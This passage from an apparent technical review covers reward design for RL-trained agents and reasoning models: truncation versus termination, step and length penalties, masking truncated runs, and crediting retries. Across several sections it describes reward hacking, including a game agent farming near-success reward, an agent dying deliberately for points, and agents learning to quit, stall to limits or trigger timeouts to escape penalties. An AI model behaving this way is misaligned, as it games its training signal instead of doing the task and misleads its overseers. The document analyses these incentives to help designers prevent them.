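### Game agents that exploited an ending

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case of survival bias from 2018. An agent learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward model that rewarded states where success seemed near. Climbing a ladder to fetch a key would have completed the level and ended the game. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could keep collecting the reward for being close.

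*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent playing Road Runner that let itself be killed on level 1. Dying sent it back to repeat part of that level, where it could earn more points than on level 2. Earlier work had already reported this behavior. The agent died to gain new points, not to protect points it already had. Because the incentive came from rewards available after the death, training code that recorded the loss of a life as a termination, with a value of zero afterwards, would have removed it.

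### Termination, truncation and the critic's prediction

Zero is clearly wrong when a limit interrupts a task that could have continued. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that train in short episodes but are supposed to perform well indefinitely. If $r$ is the reward for a step and $s'$ the state after it, the critic should learn to predict

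$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the environment ended the task}\\ r+\gamma\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

This method is called partial-episode bootstrapping. In one test, an agent moved around a small grid in episodes of three steps. One goal gave a reward of 50, another gave 20, and each move gave −1. An agent that treated the time limit as a termination always headed for the nearest goal. An agent that used bootstrapping learned to head for the goal worth 50, even from cells too far away to reach it within one episode. A Hopper agent trained with bootstrapping in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

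If the deadline is part of the task, the value after it should be zero, but the agent then has to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which every further step gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn to do without knowing how much time is left.

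Current libraries implement the distinction with two flags. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface for training environments that sets "terminated" when the state ends the episode and "truncated" when time runs out. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. The paper's example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent loses nothing if its car would crash just after the line. Treating the finish as a truncation teaches the agent to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

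In Zehnder's library, the flags enter the GAE calculation in different places. Let $m_t$ be 0 at a termination and 1 at every other step, and let $n_t$ be 0 at either kind of ending and 1 elsewhere. Then

$$\delta_t=r_t-V(s_t)+\gamma m_t V(s_{t+1}),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda n_t\hat A_{t+1}.$$

When an episode is truncated, the next entry in the stored data belongs to another episode, so the calling code has to supply the value prediction for the state where the episode was cut off. PufferLib, another training library, has a single "done" flag and no input for this prediction. A developer can get the same advantage estimates with one flag by adding $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ to the last reward, but has to know to do this.

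### When an agent's own stop counts as a truncation

A call to a "give up" tool counts as a termination under the definition Towers and colleagues use, because the ending depends on what happened in the task and not on a clock. But a developer could easily record it as a truncation, because the task was unfinished, the harness may log the episode as "stopped before completion", and Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment did not cause.

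The agent then receives the critic's prediction as if it were earned reward. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 in a state from which the agent would succeed 40% of the time. Take $\gamma=\lambda=1$ and assume the prediction stays the same when the agent stops.

| How the code records a stop | Advantage of stopping | Average advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Truncation | 0 | −0.3 |

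Under termination, the critic's error lowers both numbers by 0.3, so the agent still learns to continue. Under truncation, the error favors stopping. In general, an agent that stops under truncation gains $\hat V(s)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the true value of continuing. Training therefore steers it to stop in states where the critic is too optimistic.

Stopping also slows the correction of that error. If a share $q$ of the runs that reach this state stop there, the critic's average training target is $q\hat V+(1-q)\times 0.4$, so the gap between target and prediction is $1-q$ times what it would be if every run continued. If nine in ten runs stop, the error is corrected ten times more slowly, and if every run stops, it is never corrected. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, which need enough exploration. An agent that can trigger the bootstrap by stopping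 removes that exploration in the states where the critic is wrong.

Predicted outcomes can also be used with groups of runs. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) trains a coding agent on groups of unfinished runs, using a model that predicts each run's final reward from its early actions. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.6% of tasks, against 49.7% with a method that trains on complete runs, and reinforcement learning used 52.7% fewer tokens. Actions such as reproducing the failure or validating an edit can raise the predicted reward. The method is safest when the software chooses where to cut a run, because an agent with that choice could gain by stopping right after such an action, before its repair fails.

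For the same reason, a designer should record an episode that the agent ends itself as a termination and explicitly set the reward for stopping. The designer should use the critic's prediction of future reward only when something other than the agent cut the episode short.

### Charging for the steps that an agent skips

Recording the stop correctly doesn't solve the problem of step penalties. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and a serious attempt takes 60 steps and earns a reward of 1 with probability $p$. Trying has an expected return of $p-0.6$ and quitting has a return of 0, so training teaches the agent to quit whenever its chance of success is below 60%.

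A designer can remove this incentive by giving failed and abandoned runs the penalty for all 100 steps, even if the agent used fewer. A success still receives $1-0.6=0.4$, while every other ending receives −1. The expected return from trying is then $0.4p-(1-p)=1.4p-1$.

| Chance of success | Trying, used steps only | Quitting, used steps only | Trying, full charge | Quitting, full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
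| 0.05 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.93 | −1 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.26 | −1 |

Under the full charge, trying beats quitting by $1.4p$, so trying is better whenever the chance of success $p$ is above zero. Adding 1 to every run's total makes the rule easier to read and leaves the advantages unchanged. A success after 60 steps then earns 1.4, a faster success earns more, and everything else earns 0, so the agent gets a bonus for speed only if it succeeds. In terms of absorbing states, success leads to a state with no further charge, while failing or quitting leads to one with a charge of 0.01 per step until the horizon.

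The difference also appears in a GRPO group. Suppose one run succeeds, two fail after 60 steps each, and one quits immediately. If the penalty covers only the steps the agent used, the rewards are 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The advantages are +1.41 for the success, −0.94 for each failure and +0.47 for quitting, so the update reinforces quitting on a task that another run solved. With the full penalty, the success gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

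The effect is stronger when no episode in the group succeeds. In a group of three failures and one immediate quit, the quit gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success would get. Hard tasks produce many such groups early in training, and these can teach the agent to give up before it has learned enough to succeed. With the full penalty for quitting, all four rewards are −1, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

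### Length penalties in language models

Designers of reasoning models add length penalties mainly to save tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes several kinds. DAPO's penalty grows once a response passes a set length. LEASH strengthens its penalty during training when responses exceed a target length and weakens it when they fall below that target. Under a penalty like DAPO's, a short wrong answer scores higher than a wrong answer that passes the set length. In a group without a correct answer, the short one therefore gets a positive advantage, just as the agent that quit did.

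*StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models to make decisions with well-calibrated probabilities, separates the effects of a length penalty and the task reward. Early in training, 29% of the responses from its 9-billion-parameter model ran into the token limit, a problem the paper associates with repetitive loops. Penalizing those responses lowered the group mean, which raised the advantage of responses that ended. With the penalty in place, nearly all responses ended properly even when random noise replaced the reward for good predictions. A length penalty can thus teach a model to stop even though the penalty carries no information about whether the answer is good. The designers wanted the model to stop in this experiment. Responses under 16 tokens generally got negative advantages, although their share still rose from 1% to 3% in a smaller model.

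A penalty can also shorten responses by removing hard tasks from the update. In *DLER* (2025), any response over the limit of 4,000 tokens earned zero. Early in training, all 16 responses to about half the prompts were over the limit, so those prompts gave no signal. The model learned mostly from problems it could already solve briefly, and its responses settled at about 2,000 tokens. Dynamic sampling, which keeps prompts without a signal from dominating the batch, let the model use more of the allowed length.

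*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the length penalty for correct answers to hard problems, so that the model can reason longer where it needs to. The penalty for wrong answers has a fixed strength, and responses cut off at the limit always get the full penalty, so the model can't use up the budget without being penalized. A quick wrong answer can still score better than a long one, because the penalty starts only in a zone just below the limit.

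Some training setups encourage longer responses instead. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, reports that responses kept getting longer even on questions that the model had solved at its first attempt. The paper attributes this to a loss that weights every token equally, which gives longer responses more total weight. The lengthening fits this explanation but does not rule out others. If the explanation is right, changing the value after the ending would not stop the lengthening, because the cause is the response's weight in the update.

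These experiments on response length show that length penalties can change when a model stops, but not that a tool-using agent learns to abandon tasks it could have solved. The closest case in agent-like training remains the reasoning controller described earlier.

### When giving up is the right decision

The full charge has its own drawback, which is that it leads the agent to waste steps. An agent with a 5% chance of success will always try, so 1,000 such tasks would take 60,000 steps and produce about 50 successes. The agent also has no reason to stop once an attempt has clearly failed, because it is charged the same for stopping after 20 steps as for continuing to 100. *Before the Rollout Ends* cites work in which this kind of waste already occurs, with agents stopping only after many unnecessary interactions and using substantial compute to retry after failures.

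Whether the 60% threshold in the example is a mistake depends on what the step cost represents. If 100 steps really cost as much as one success is worth, quitting below 60% is correct, and the full charge would train the agent to waste money. If the designer chose 0.01 only to discourage rambling, the threshold is an unintended side effect.

A designer who wants some other threshold can set it directly. Charge a failed run $F$ and an abandoned one $Q$, and let a success still earn 0.4. Trying is better than quitting when

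$$0.4p-(1-p)F>-Q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{F-Q}{0.4+F}.$$

With $F=0.6$ and $Q=0$, the threshold is 0.6. Raising $Q$ to 0.5 lowers it to 0.1, and setting $Q$ equal to $F$ removes it. The threshold depends mostly on how much the penalty for failure exceeds the penalty for giving up. If the designer knows a task is impossible, the agent should instead earn the success reward for stopping. Otherwise the penalty for giving up would teach it to keep acting, possibly with harmful side effects, when it should report that the task can't be done.

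Any such threshold works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of success, and adjusting the reward for quitting may not teach it to do so. In *StartLux-Decision*, calibration improved with rewards based on proper scores, which are highest on average when a model states its true probability. Replacing the length penalty with a bonus for ending the response did not improve calibration. The tasks were single decisions rather than long agent runs, but the result suggests that a designer who wants an agent to give up at the right time should train its predictions of success as well as adjust the reward for quitting.

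## What to do with runs that hit a time or length limit

When a run reaches a time or length limit, the engineer has to decide how to use it in the training update. One option, covered in the previous section, is to replace the missing rewards with a critic's prediction. Many teams take a simpler approach and either count the run as a failure or mask all of its tokens, which is called overlong filtering.

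### Why engineers mask truncated runs

A truncated run may have been heading toward a correct answer. A model that needs 8,500 tokens for a correct solution but has only 8,000 gets the same zero as a model that went wrong in the first line. For this reason, DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, introduced overlong filtering, which masks truncated runs so that they don't affect the training update. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, summarize DAPO's finding that, under a 16,000-token limit, penalizing truncated answers could confuse the model, while masking them stabilized training and improved performance. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) report in *EasyPPO* that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade also leaves out truncated runs during the stage of its mathematics training with a 24,000-token limit.

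Agents can also run out of steps or time. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained on about 4,500 software tasks with compact filtering, which masks every run that fills its context, uses up its steps or spends 20 minutes generating. The rule was mainly meant to avoid reinforcing bad behavior in runs that pass the tests. For example, an agent may fix a bug in its first ten steps, then edit random files and never submit. If the tests still pass, the update reinforces the random edits too. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

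During a training run with the filter on, the agent wrote less per step but took more steps. Together AI counts this as a benefit because the agent spreads its reasoning over the task. The agent may also have taken more steps because the filter gave it less reason to avoid the step limit. We can't tell these explanations apart without step counts from a run with the filter off, and none are reported.

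Even without a mask, the designer can prevent undeserved success by giving a reward of 0 to any run that ends without a submission and keeping that run in the update. The random edits then get no reward, and a failing run still counts as a failure.

### How a failing run escapes its negative update

Of the four example runs, A and B succeed. Suppose C fails by submitting a wrong patch and D by reaching the token limit. The table shows the GRPO advantages under three rules.

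| Rule | A | B | C, wrong patch | D, out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count D as a failure | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Compute the group average with D, then mask D | +1 | +1 | −1 | no update |
| Remove D, then compute the group average | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |

C and D both failed, but under either mask only C is penalized. If the software removes D from the group before computing the average, C's penalty grows, because C is then the only failure among three runs. The update makes submitting less likely in contexts like C's and makes the alternatives more likely, including continuing until the limit. An agent can therefore come to hit the limit more often without any plan to avoid penalties.

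### What masking makes the agent optimize

An engineer using PPO can mask truncated runs for the policy, the critic, or both. Zhou and colleagues derived the effect of masking them for both. They consider a single task and treat a whole run $\tau$ as one action with probability $\pi(\tau)$ and reward $R(\tau)$. Let $C$ be the set of runs that finish before the limit, and $P$ the probability that a run is in $C$.

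A critic that sees only completed runs learns to predict their average reward:

$$V_C=\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\tau\in C}\pi(\tau)R(\tau).$$

Both the sum and $P$ depend on the model's weights, so the quotient rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla V_C=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\tau\in C}R(\tau)\nabla\pi(\tau)-V_C\,\frac{\nabla P}{P}.$$

The completion probability is the sum of $\pi(\tau)$ over $C$, so $\nabla P=\sum_{\tau\in C}\nabla\pi(\tau)$. Substituting this combines the two terms:

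$$\nabla V_C=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\tau\in C}\big(R(\tau)-V_C\big)\nabla\pi(\tau).$$

Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and $\pi(\tau)/P$ is the probability of a run given that it finished, the result is

$$\nabla V_C=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V_C)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\mid C\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average update of a trainer that drops truncated runs and subtracts the prediction of a critic trained on completed ones. This trainer therefore increases the average reward of the runs that finish, but does not directly train the policy to finish.

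The missing part is easy to find if truncated runs earn 0. The average reward over all runs is then $J=P\,V_C$, and by the product rule

$$\nabla J=P\,\nabla V_C+V_C\,\nabla P.$$

The first term improves the runs that finish, and the second gives the policy credit for finishing more often. Masking both models keeps the first term but removes the credit for finishing more often.

For example, an agent using a brief strategy might complete 90% of its runs and get 60% of those right, so it solves 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of tasks. With a thorough strategy, it might complete 30% and get 90% of those right, which solves 27%. The filtered objective is 60% for the brief strategy and 90% for the thorough one, so training favors the thorough strategy even though it solves half as many tasks.

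The derivation assumes a perfectly accurate critic and leaves out PPO's clipping. Real critics also make a prediction at every token, and Zhou and colleagues note that the identity need not hold exactly at that level. The token-level version still has a similar flaw. With an accurate filtered critic, a token's expected advantage compares only the continuations that finish, so a token that makes truncation more likely isn't penalized for that.

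### The experiment

To test the rules, Zhou and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with graded scores. Each batch had 512 runs, 32 for each of 16 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. They trained the critic alone for 30 steps before they began updating the policy.

With truncated runs masked for both models, the reward on completed runs rose while the truncated share approached 1, so the average reward over all runs stayed low, as the derivation predicts. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems with an 8,192-token limit, truncation also rose and scores fell under the same masking.

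Without a mask, the reward on the programming problems collapsed repeatedly. Of the three rules, applying the mask only to the policy, while the critic still learned from every run, gave the highest overall reward and the least truncation. Truncation still spiked near step 160, and the reward fell at the same time.

### Masking only the policy's update

A critic that sees all runs predicts the overall average $J$ instead of $V_C$. Zhou and colleagues show that the policy's average update over completed runs becomes

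$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-J)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\mid C\big]=\nabla V_C+(V_C-J)\,\nabla\log P.$$

If completed runs earn more than the average run, the new term favors finishing. Truncated runs still affect training indirectly by lowering the baseline for the other runs.

The correction is only partial. When truncated runs earn 0, $V_C-J$ equals $(1-P)V_C$, so the average update over all runs is $P\,\nabla V_C+(1-P)V_C\,\nabla P$. The second term should be $V_C\,\nabla P$, so the policy gets only a fraction $1-P$ of the credit it should get for finishing. If 10% of runs hit the limit, that fraction is one tenth.

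Zhou and colleagues show that the total bias approaches zero as truncation becomes rare. This happens because truncated runs then contribute little to any update. But the credit for finishing also falls to nearly zero, so training does little to limit truncation until it is already common.

Suppose the agent picks one of the two strategies at the start of each run, currently with equal probability. The table gives the average advantage that each choice contributes to the update, counting masked runs as 0. Training shifts the agent toward the choice with the larger average.

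| Rule | Baseline | Brief | Thorough | Where training leads | Tasks solved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count truncated runs as failures | 0.405 | +0.135 | −0.135 | Always brief | 54% |
| Mask for the policy and the critic | 0.675 | −0.068 | +0.068 | Always thorough | 27% |
| Mask for the policy only | 0.405 | +0.176 | +0.149 | One run in three thorough | 45% |

In the last row, the brief strategy starts ahead, but its lead is a tenth of what it is without a mask. As the agent uses the brief strategy more often, the baseline rises. Once the baseline reaches 0.45, the two strategies yield the same amount and the agent stops shifting toward the brief one. At that point, 30% of runs still hit the limit.

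Results for masking only the policy are also mixed. On the programming benchmark, the best validation score rose from 12.9 without a mask to 13.9 with it, and on a search task it rose from 39.5 to 41.7. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it fell from 64.1 to 60.7, and the run later collapsed. Zhou and colleagues reached 14.8, 43.2 and 65.5 on the same three tasks by adding two changes to how the critic learns, which reduce the influence of tasks with very noisy rewards. Most of these scores come from single runs. When they repeated the programming experiment with three critic initializations, two of the three runs with only the mask collapsed, but none with the full method did. Much of the instability therefore comes from the critic rather than from how truncated runs are treated.

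### Baselines that depend on what the agent chose

The same problem can occur without any mask. Suppose the trainer keeps truncated runs in the update but gives them their own baseline, $V_T$, the average reward of truncated runs. The correct gradient has three parts:

$$\nabla J=P\,\nabla V_C+(1-P)\,\nabla V_T+(V_C-V_T)\,\nabla P.$$

Applying the derivation above to completed and truncated runs separately gives the first two parts but not the third. Each run is compared only with runs that ended the same way, so the average advantage is zero for both groups, even if one outcome is much better than the other.

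In general, a baseline that depends on an event the agent chooses removes the credit for choosing it. This violates the condition from the first section that the baseline must be fixed before the model draws the token. A trainer would make the same mistake if it grouped runs by how often the agent restarted or compacted its context and used each group's average as its baseline.

### When masking helped and when it hurt

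Other experiments with masking disagree, partly because their limits and their truncated runs differ.

| Source | Training task | Limit | Reported effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics | 8,000 tokens | Clear benefit |
| | | 16,000 tokens | Smaller benefit |
| | | 24,000 tokens | About equal |
| | | 32,000 tokens | Slightly worse |
| Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent* | Mathematics with Python | 8,000, then 12,000 tokens | No benefit, more truncation |
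| Together AI | Software engineering | Context, steps and time | Prevented or delayed collapse |
| Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | Long reasoning | Token limit | Learning stalled |

Liu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO in stages and either masking truncated answers or giving them a negative reward at each stage. At the start of the 8,000-token stage, about 30% of answers exceeded the limit. The average answer had a little over 5,000 tokens, so the truncated ones contained nearly half of all generated tokens. Since the loss weighted every token equally, penalizing truncated answers would have let reasoning that was unfinished but possibly sound dominate the update.

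At 32,000 tokens, masking lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 71.4 to 70.2 and on a recent set of programming problems from 48.0 to 45.1. The AIME difference is small, less than twice the standard deviation of a single score (about 0.7). Each stage began from a model trained with masking in the previous stage, so the experiment does not compare always masking with never masking.

The difference between the training limit and the test limit could explain much of this pattern. Liu and colleagues normally allow their models 32,000 tokens in tests. An answer that exceeds 8,000 tokens in training might still succeed in the test, so penalizing it is often wrong, but an answer that exceeds 32,000 tokens would fail the test as well, so penalizing it is right. The model trained without masking was also more concise, and it stayed slightly ahead when the test allowed 64,000 tokens.

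The effect of masking also depends on what the truncated runs contain. Shang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons using a Python interpreter. They found that masking increased the truncated share, and they suspect that many overlong responses were repetitive, so that without a penalty nothing taught the model to stop repeating itself. When they counted truncated runs as failures, the truncated share sometimes rose above 10% but fell again within a few steps. They do not report figures for the masked version. In Verma's data, by contrast, a large share of sound runs routinely hit the limit, so masking removed most of the batch and left too few runs per group to compare. The remedy was to raise the limit.

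A developer can find out which case applies by resuming a sample of truncated runs with the limit doubled. If many of them succeed, the limit is too low for the task. If they keep repeating themselves, they should be counted as failures. Using the resumed runs' success rate as a reward would be a mistake. If 30% of them succeed and every truncated run therefore earns 0.3, an agent with less than a 30% chance of success would earn more on average by stalling until the limit.

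### Choosing between penalties, masks and mixed rules

Some designers penalize truncated runs only if they show specific defects. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a Huawei Cloud report on a tool-using agent with 30 billion parameters, says that masking may bias a policy toward longer responses. Its rule checks every truncated run for simple defects such as redundant or repeated tool calls. The rule excludes runs that pass from the update and gives the others a negative reward. The checks target a problem in the report's data, where failed runs often repeated tool calls until the context was full instead of asking the user for missing information.

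The report doesn't compare its method with a plain mask or a plain penalty. In principle, an agent could learn to vary its useless calls just enough to pass the checks, because a failing run that looks orderly still gets no negative update. The checks can also flag good work, since two similar tool calls with different inputs can be a sensible way to verify a result. When Shang and colleagues tried to select against repeated word sequences in successful runs, their model's reasoning scores fell.

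| Rule | Failing run at the limit | Sound run at the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | Negative update | Negative update | Punishes good work if the limit is too low |
| Mask for the policy and the critic | No update | No update | No credit for finishing |
| Mask for the policy only | No update, but lowers the baseline | Same | Little credit for finishing while truncation is rare |
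| Mask only runs that pass checks | Negative update if it fails a check | Usually no update | The agent can learn to pass the checks |

If the agent will face the same limit in use, counting truncated runs as failures is the best default. The limit is then part of the task, so the agent needs to know how close it is to reaching it. If the training limit is lower than the real one only to save computing time, masking truncated runs can be reasonable for a while, provided they still count in the baseline. With GRPO, this means computing the group average before applying the mask. If the software compacts the agent's context, the mask should also apply to all of a run's segments or none, because keeping only some, such as the last one, causes separate problems.

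### Separating faults from limits that the agent can cause

*AgentOmnia* discards runs affected by temporary failures of an outside service, environment setup errors, unexpected shutdowns, or timeouts while the software computes the reward. It treats these failures as outside the policy's influence.

An agent can cause a timeout itself. In Together AI's setup, a patch whose tests take more than five minutes earns 0, the same as a patch that fails them. This is sensible for a coding agent, because a patch can contain an endless loop. If the software dropped these runs instead, an agent that could not fix a bug would escape the penalty by writing code that never finishes. An agent can also cause a sudden shutdown, for instance if its program uses up all the memory.

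The 20-minute limit on generation in the same system is harder to classify, because a run can reach it when the agent writes too much or when the environment is slow. During development, thousands of simultaneous containers overloaded the server that managed them and eventually crashed it. No single agent's decisions caused that kind of delay, but compact filtering treats a run delayed this way the same as one in which the agent used up the time.

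The label should therefore record the cause of an ending and not just the event. Several design choices make the cause easier to establish:

- Measure the agent's budget in tokens, tool calls or processor time instead of clock time, so that a busy server does not use it up.
- End the tool call instead of the run. In Shang and colleagues' system, code that takes too long returns a timeout message, and the agent continues from there.
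- Let the software that manages the sandbox write the error code, in a place that the agent can't edit.
- Replay the recorded actions in a fresh sandbox. If the timeout occurs again, the actions probably caused it.

Replay works only if the environment behaves the same way each time. *AgentOmnia* checks this for another purpose, by having software repeat a successful run and confirming that it always leads to the same state.

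Even genuine faults are more likely to interrupt long runs. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a server error, a 20-step run has a 2% chance of being interrupted and a 100-step run has a 9.5% chance, so dropping interrupted runs would remove the long ones almost five times as often. Resuming from a state saved just before the fault avoids this bias. If that is impossible, the trainer can discard the whole group of runs for that task.

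When it's unclear why a run hit the limit, counting it as a failure is usually safer than dropping it. A few false failures add noise and a slight preference for shorter runs, but dropping runs whose endings the agent can cause lets it avoid a recorded failure on any task it is about to fail.

### Which logged figures reveal trouble

The most useful check is to plot the average reward over all runs, the average reward over the runs in the update, and the share of runs that were truncated. In the failed experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the reward on completed runs improved, while the other two curves showed that the agent was finishing less and less of its work. A developer who logs only the runs in the update would miss this decline.

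Endings need separate counts for correct submissions, wrong submissions, each type of limit and each type of fault. If wrong submissions become rarer while correct ones stay level and limit endings increase, the agent is probably hitting limits in runs where it would otherwise have submitted a wrong answer, and the mask excludes those runs from the training update. A fault rate that rises during training, while the servers and the load stay the same, suggests that the agent is causing some of the faults.

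Verma recommends tracking what share of the batch each safety setting drops. Counting tokens as well as runs helps, because truncated runs are the longest. If 10% of runs reach a 32,768-token limit and the others average 8,000 tokens, the mask removes 31% of all generated tokens.

The number of usable groups should be tracked as well as the number of usable runs. If truncated runs are dropped, and each run in a group of eight has a 70% chance of truncation, about a quarter of groups will have fewer than two runs left to compare. The other groups can still be useless if their remaining runs all earned the same reward.

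High critic accuracy does not necessarily mean that training is going well. Engineers often log explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. In one of the comparison runs by Zhou and colleagues, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

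## How to count restarts and repeated attempts

Some agents can abandon an attempt and begin the same task again. Unlike quitting for good, restarting gives the agent another chance at the reward, so developers have to choose how to count the attempts. They can score and train on only the last attempt, treat each attempt as a separate episode, or treat all the attempts as one episode and count everything the agent used toward it.

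### Three success rates from the same attempts

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.2, and the agent stops at its first success or after five attempts. The table gives the expected results for 10,000 such chains, rounded to whole numbers.

| Outcome | Chains | Attempts used | Success fraction within the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on attempt 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
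| Success on attempt 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 50% |
| Success on attempt 3 | 1,280 | 3,840 | 33% |
| Success on attempt 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 25% |
| Success on attempt 5 | 819 | 4,096 | 20% |
| Five failures | 3,277 | 16,384 | 0% |

The last attempt succeeds in 6,723 chains, or 67%. Pooling all 33,616 attempts gives a success rate of 20%. Averaging the last column over the chains gives about 36%.

The 20% is the chance that a single try succeeds, and the 67% is the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds. The 36% measures neither, because it is an average by chain. A chain ends as soon as it succeeds, so successes are concentrated in short chains, and this average gives one successful first attempt as much weight as five failures together.

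Statisticians call it optional stopping when the results so far decide whether to continue. Wald's identity explains why it leaves the pooled rate alone. Let $r_k$ be the result of attempt $k$, $p$ the success chance and $N$ the number of attempts. Whether attempt $k$ takes place depends only on the attempts before it, so its own result still averages $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N}r_k\Big]=\sum_{k}P(N\ge k)\,p=p\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

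In the example, 0.2 × 3.36 = 0.67. The identity no longer applies if whether an attempt counts depends on its result, as when an agent runs the tests, sees them fail and restarts, and the trainer drops the abandoned attempt.

The identity holds for each task separately, but a batch mixes tasks. If half the tasks have a success chance of 0.4 and the other half are impossible, the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but the pooled rate is 12.6% because the impossible tasks always use all five attempts. The identity also applies to expected totals, while a trainer divides the actual totals of a small group. For a task with a 20% success chance and no limit on attempts, the pooled rate averages 40% for a single chain and about 21% for 16 chains.

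### What each rule teaches

If every attempt is its own episode, the value after a failed attempt is zero, as though the agent could not try again. But in the example, after one failure, the agent still has a 0.59 probability of succeeding within the remaining four attempts. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.1, the expected total penalty is 0.30, so the remaining attempts are worth 0.30.

| Rule | Value after a failed first attempt | Gain from succeeding on the first attempt instead |
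|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is an episode | 0 | 1 |
| Whole chain, attempts free | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Whole chain, 0.1 per attempt | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The per-attempt rule therefore trains the agent most strongly to get the first attempt right. When retries carry no penalty, the whole-chain rule does this only weakly, because the agent can usually recover from a failed first attempt.

Training only on the last attempt has the same flaw as masking truncated runs. The update increases the success rate of the attempts that the agent submits, no matter how many it discards first. The tokens that call for a restart are in a discarded attempt, so training never rewards or penalizes them for what followed.

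### Experiments with credit for each attempt

*Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of crediting a model's attempts when the model is told after each one whether it was right. One method gives every attempt in a chain the chain's final result. Another gives each attempt its own result and uses the results of other chains' attempts at the same position as a baseline. This baseline is safe because the position is known before the attempt begins.

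The third version multiplies each attempt's advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail, because a success improves the final result only if they would have failed. With a success chance of 0.2 and five attempts, the weights are 0.41 (the figure in the table above), 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. Ildiz and colleagues prove that these weights give the correct gradient for eventual success if an attempt depends on the number of earlier attempts but not on their content.

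On mathematics problems and mazes, crediting each attempt with its own result raised first-attempt success and used the fewest attempts. A weighted version of this method achieved the highest eventual success, mainly by correcting more errors on the second attempt. Crediting every attempt in the chain with the final result did worst on both tasks. On a synthetic path-finding task, though, it beat the unweighted per-attempt method, perhaps because a failed first attempt can still help the next one succeed. The comparisons are based on single runs, except those on the smallest and largest mazes with two attempts.

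*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a model that needs as few failed attempts as possible, and tests it only on its first answer. During training, the software starts 16 chains per problem. If the first answer in a chain is wrong, the model gets a message that it was wrong and one retry. Each attempt gets its own advantage, relative to the average over all attempts in the group. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.0% on seven benchmarks, against 28.8% with ordinary GRPO. In a smaller test, the method also beat giving the whole chain one shared reward.

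Using the pooled average as a baseline biases the gradient, because the average's denominator depends on how many attempts the agent needed. Dao and colleagues show that it subtracts $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/\tau]$ from the gradient, where $\tau$ is the group's total number of attempts. This slightly weakens the incentive to succeed early, by about 1% with 16 chains, a success chance of 0.2 and no limit on attempts.

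The attempts in a chain also shared one token budget, which was a more practical problem. Late in training, more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's chains reached the limit, compared with less than 10% with GRPO, and scores fell at the same time. This doesn't prove that truncation caused the decline, but giving each attempt its own budget would at least keep a long failure from using up the retry's tokens.

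The two sets of results are compatible when we consider how the model will be used. Crediting each attempt with its own result is a good choice if the model will get only one try. If it can retry with reliable feedback, earlier attempts should get credit only for their effect on the final result.

A designer can also join attempts partially. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) adds the rewards of later attempts to each attempt's return, multiplied by a discount factor once for the next attempt, twice for the one after that, and so on. A factor of 0 makes every attempt a separate episode, and a factor of 1 joins them fully. At 0.6, a failed attempt followed by a success has a return of 0.6. If five attempts fail before the success, the first attempt's return is about 0.08. A chain that never succeeds has a return of 0 however many attempts it contains, whereas a penalty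 per attempt would give longer failed chains a lower return.

Passing rewards back across attempts can reinforce the mistakes that made a retry necessary. To prevent this, *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) identifies the step where an attempt went wrong and blocks later rewards from reaching that step and everything after it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* points out the opposite error in failed runs, where a shared negative advantage also penalizes retries that worked.

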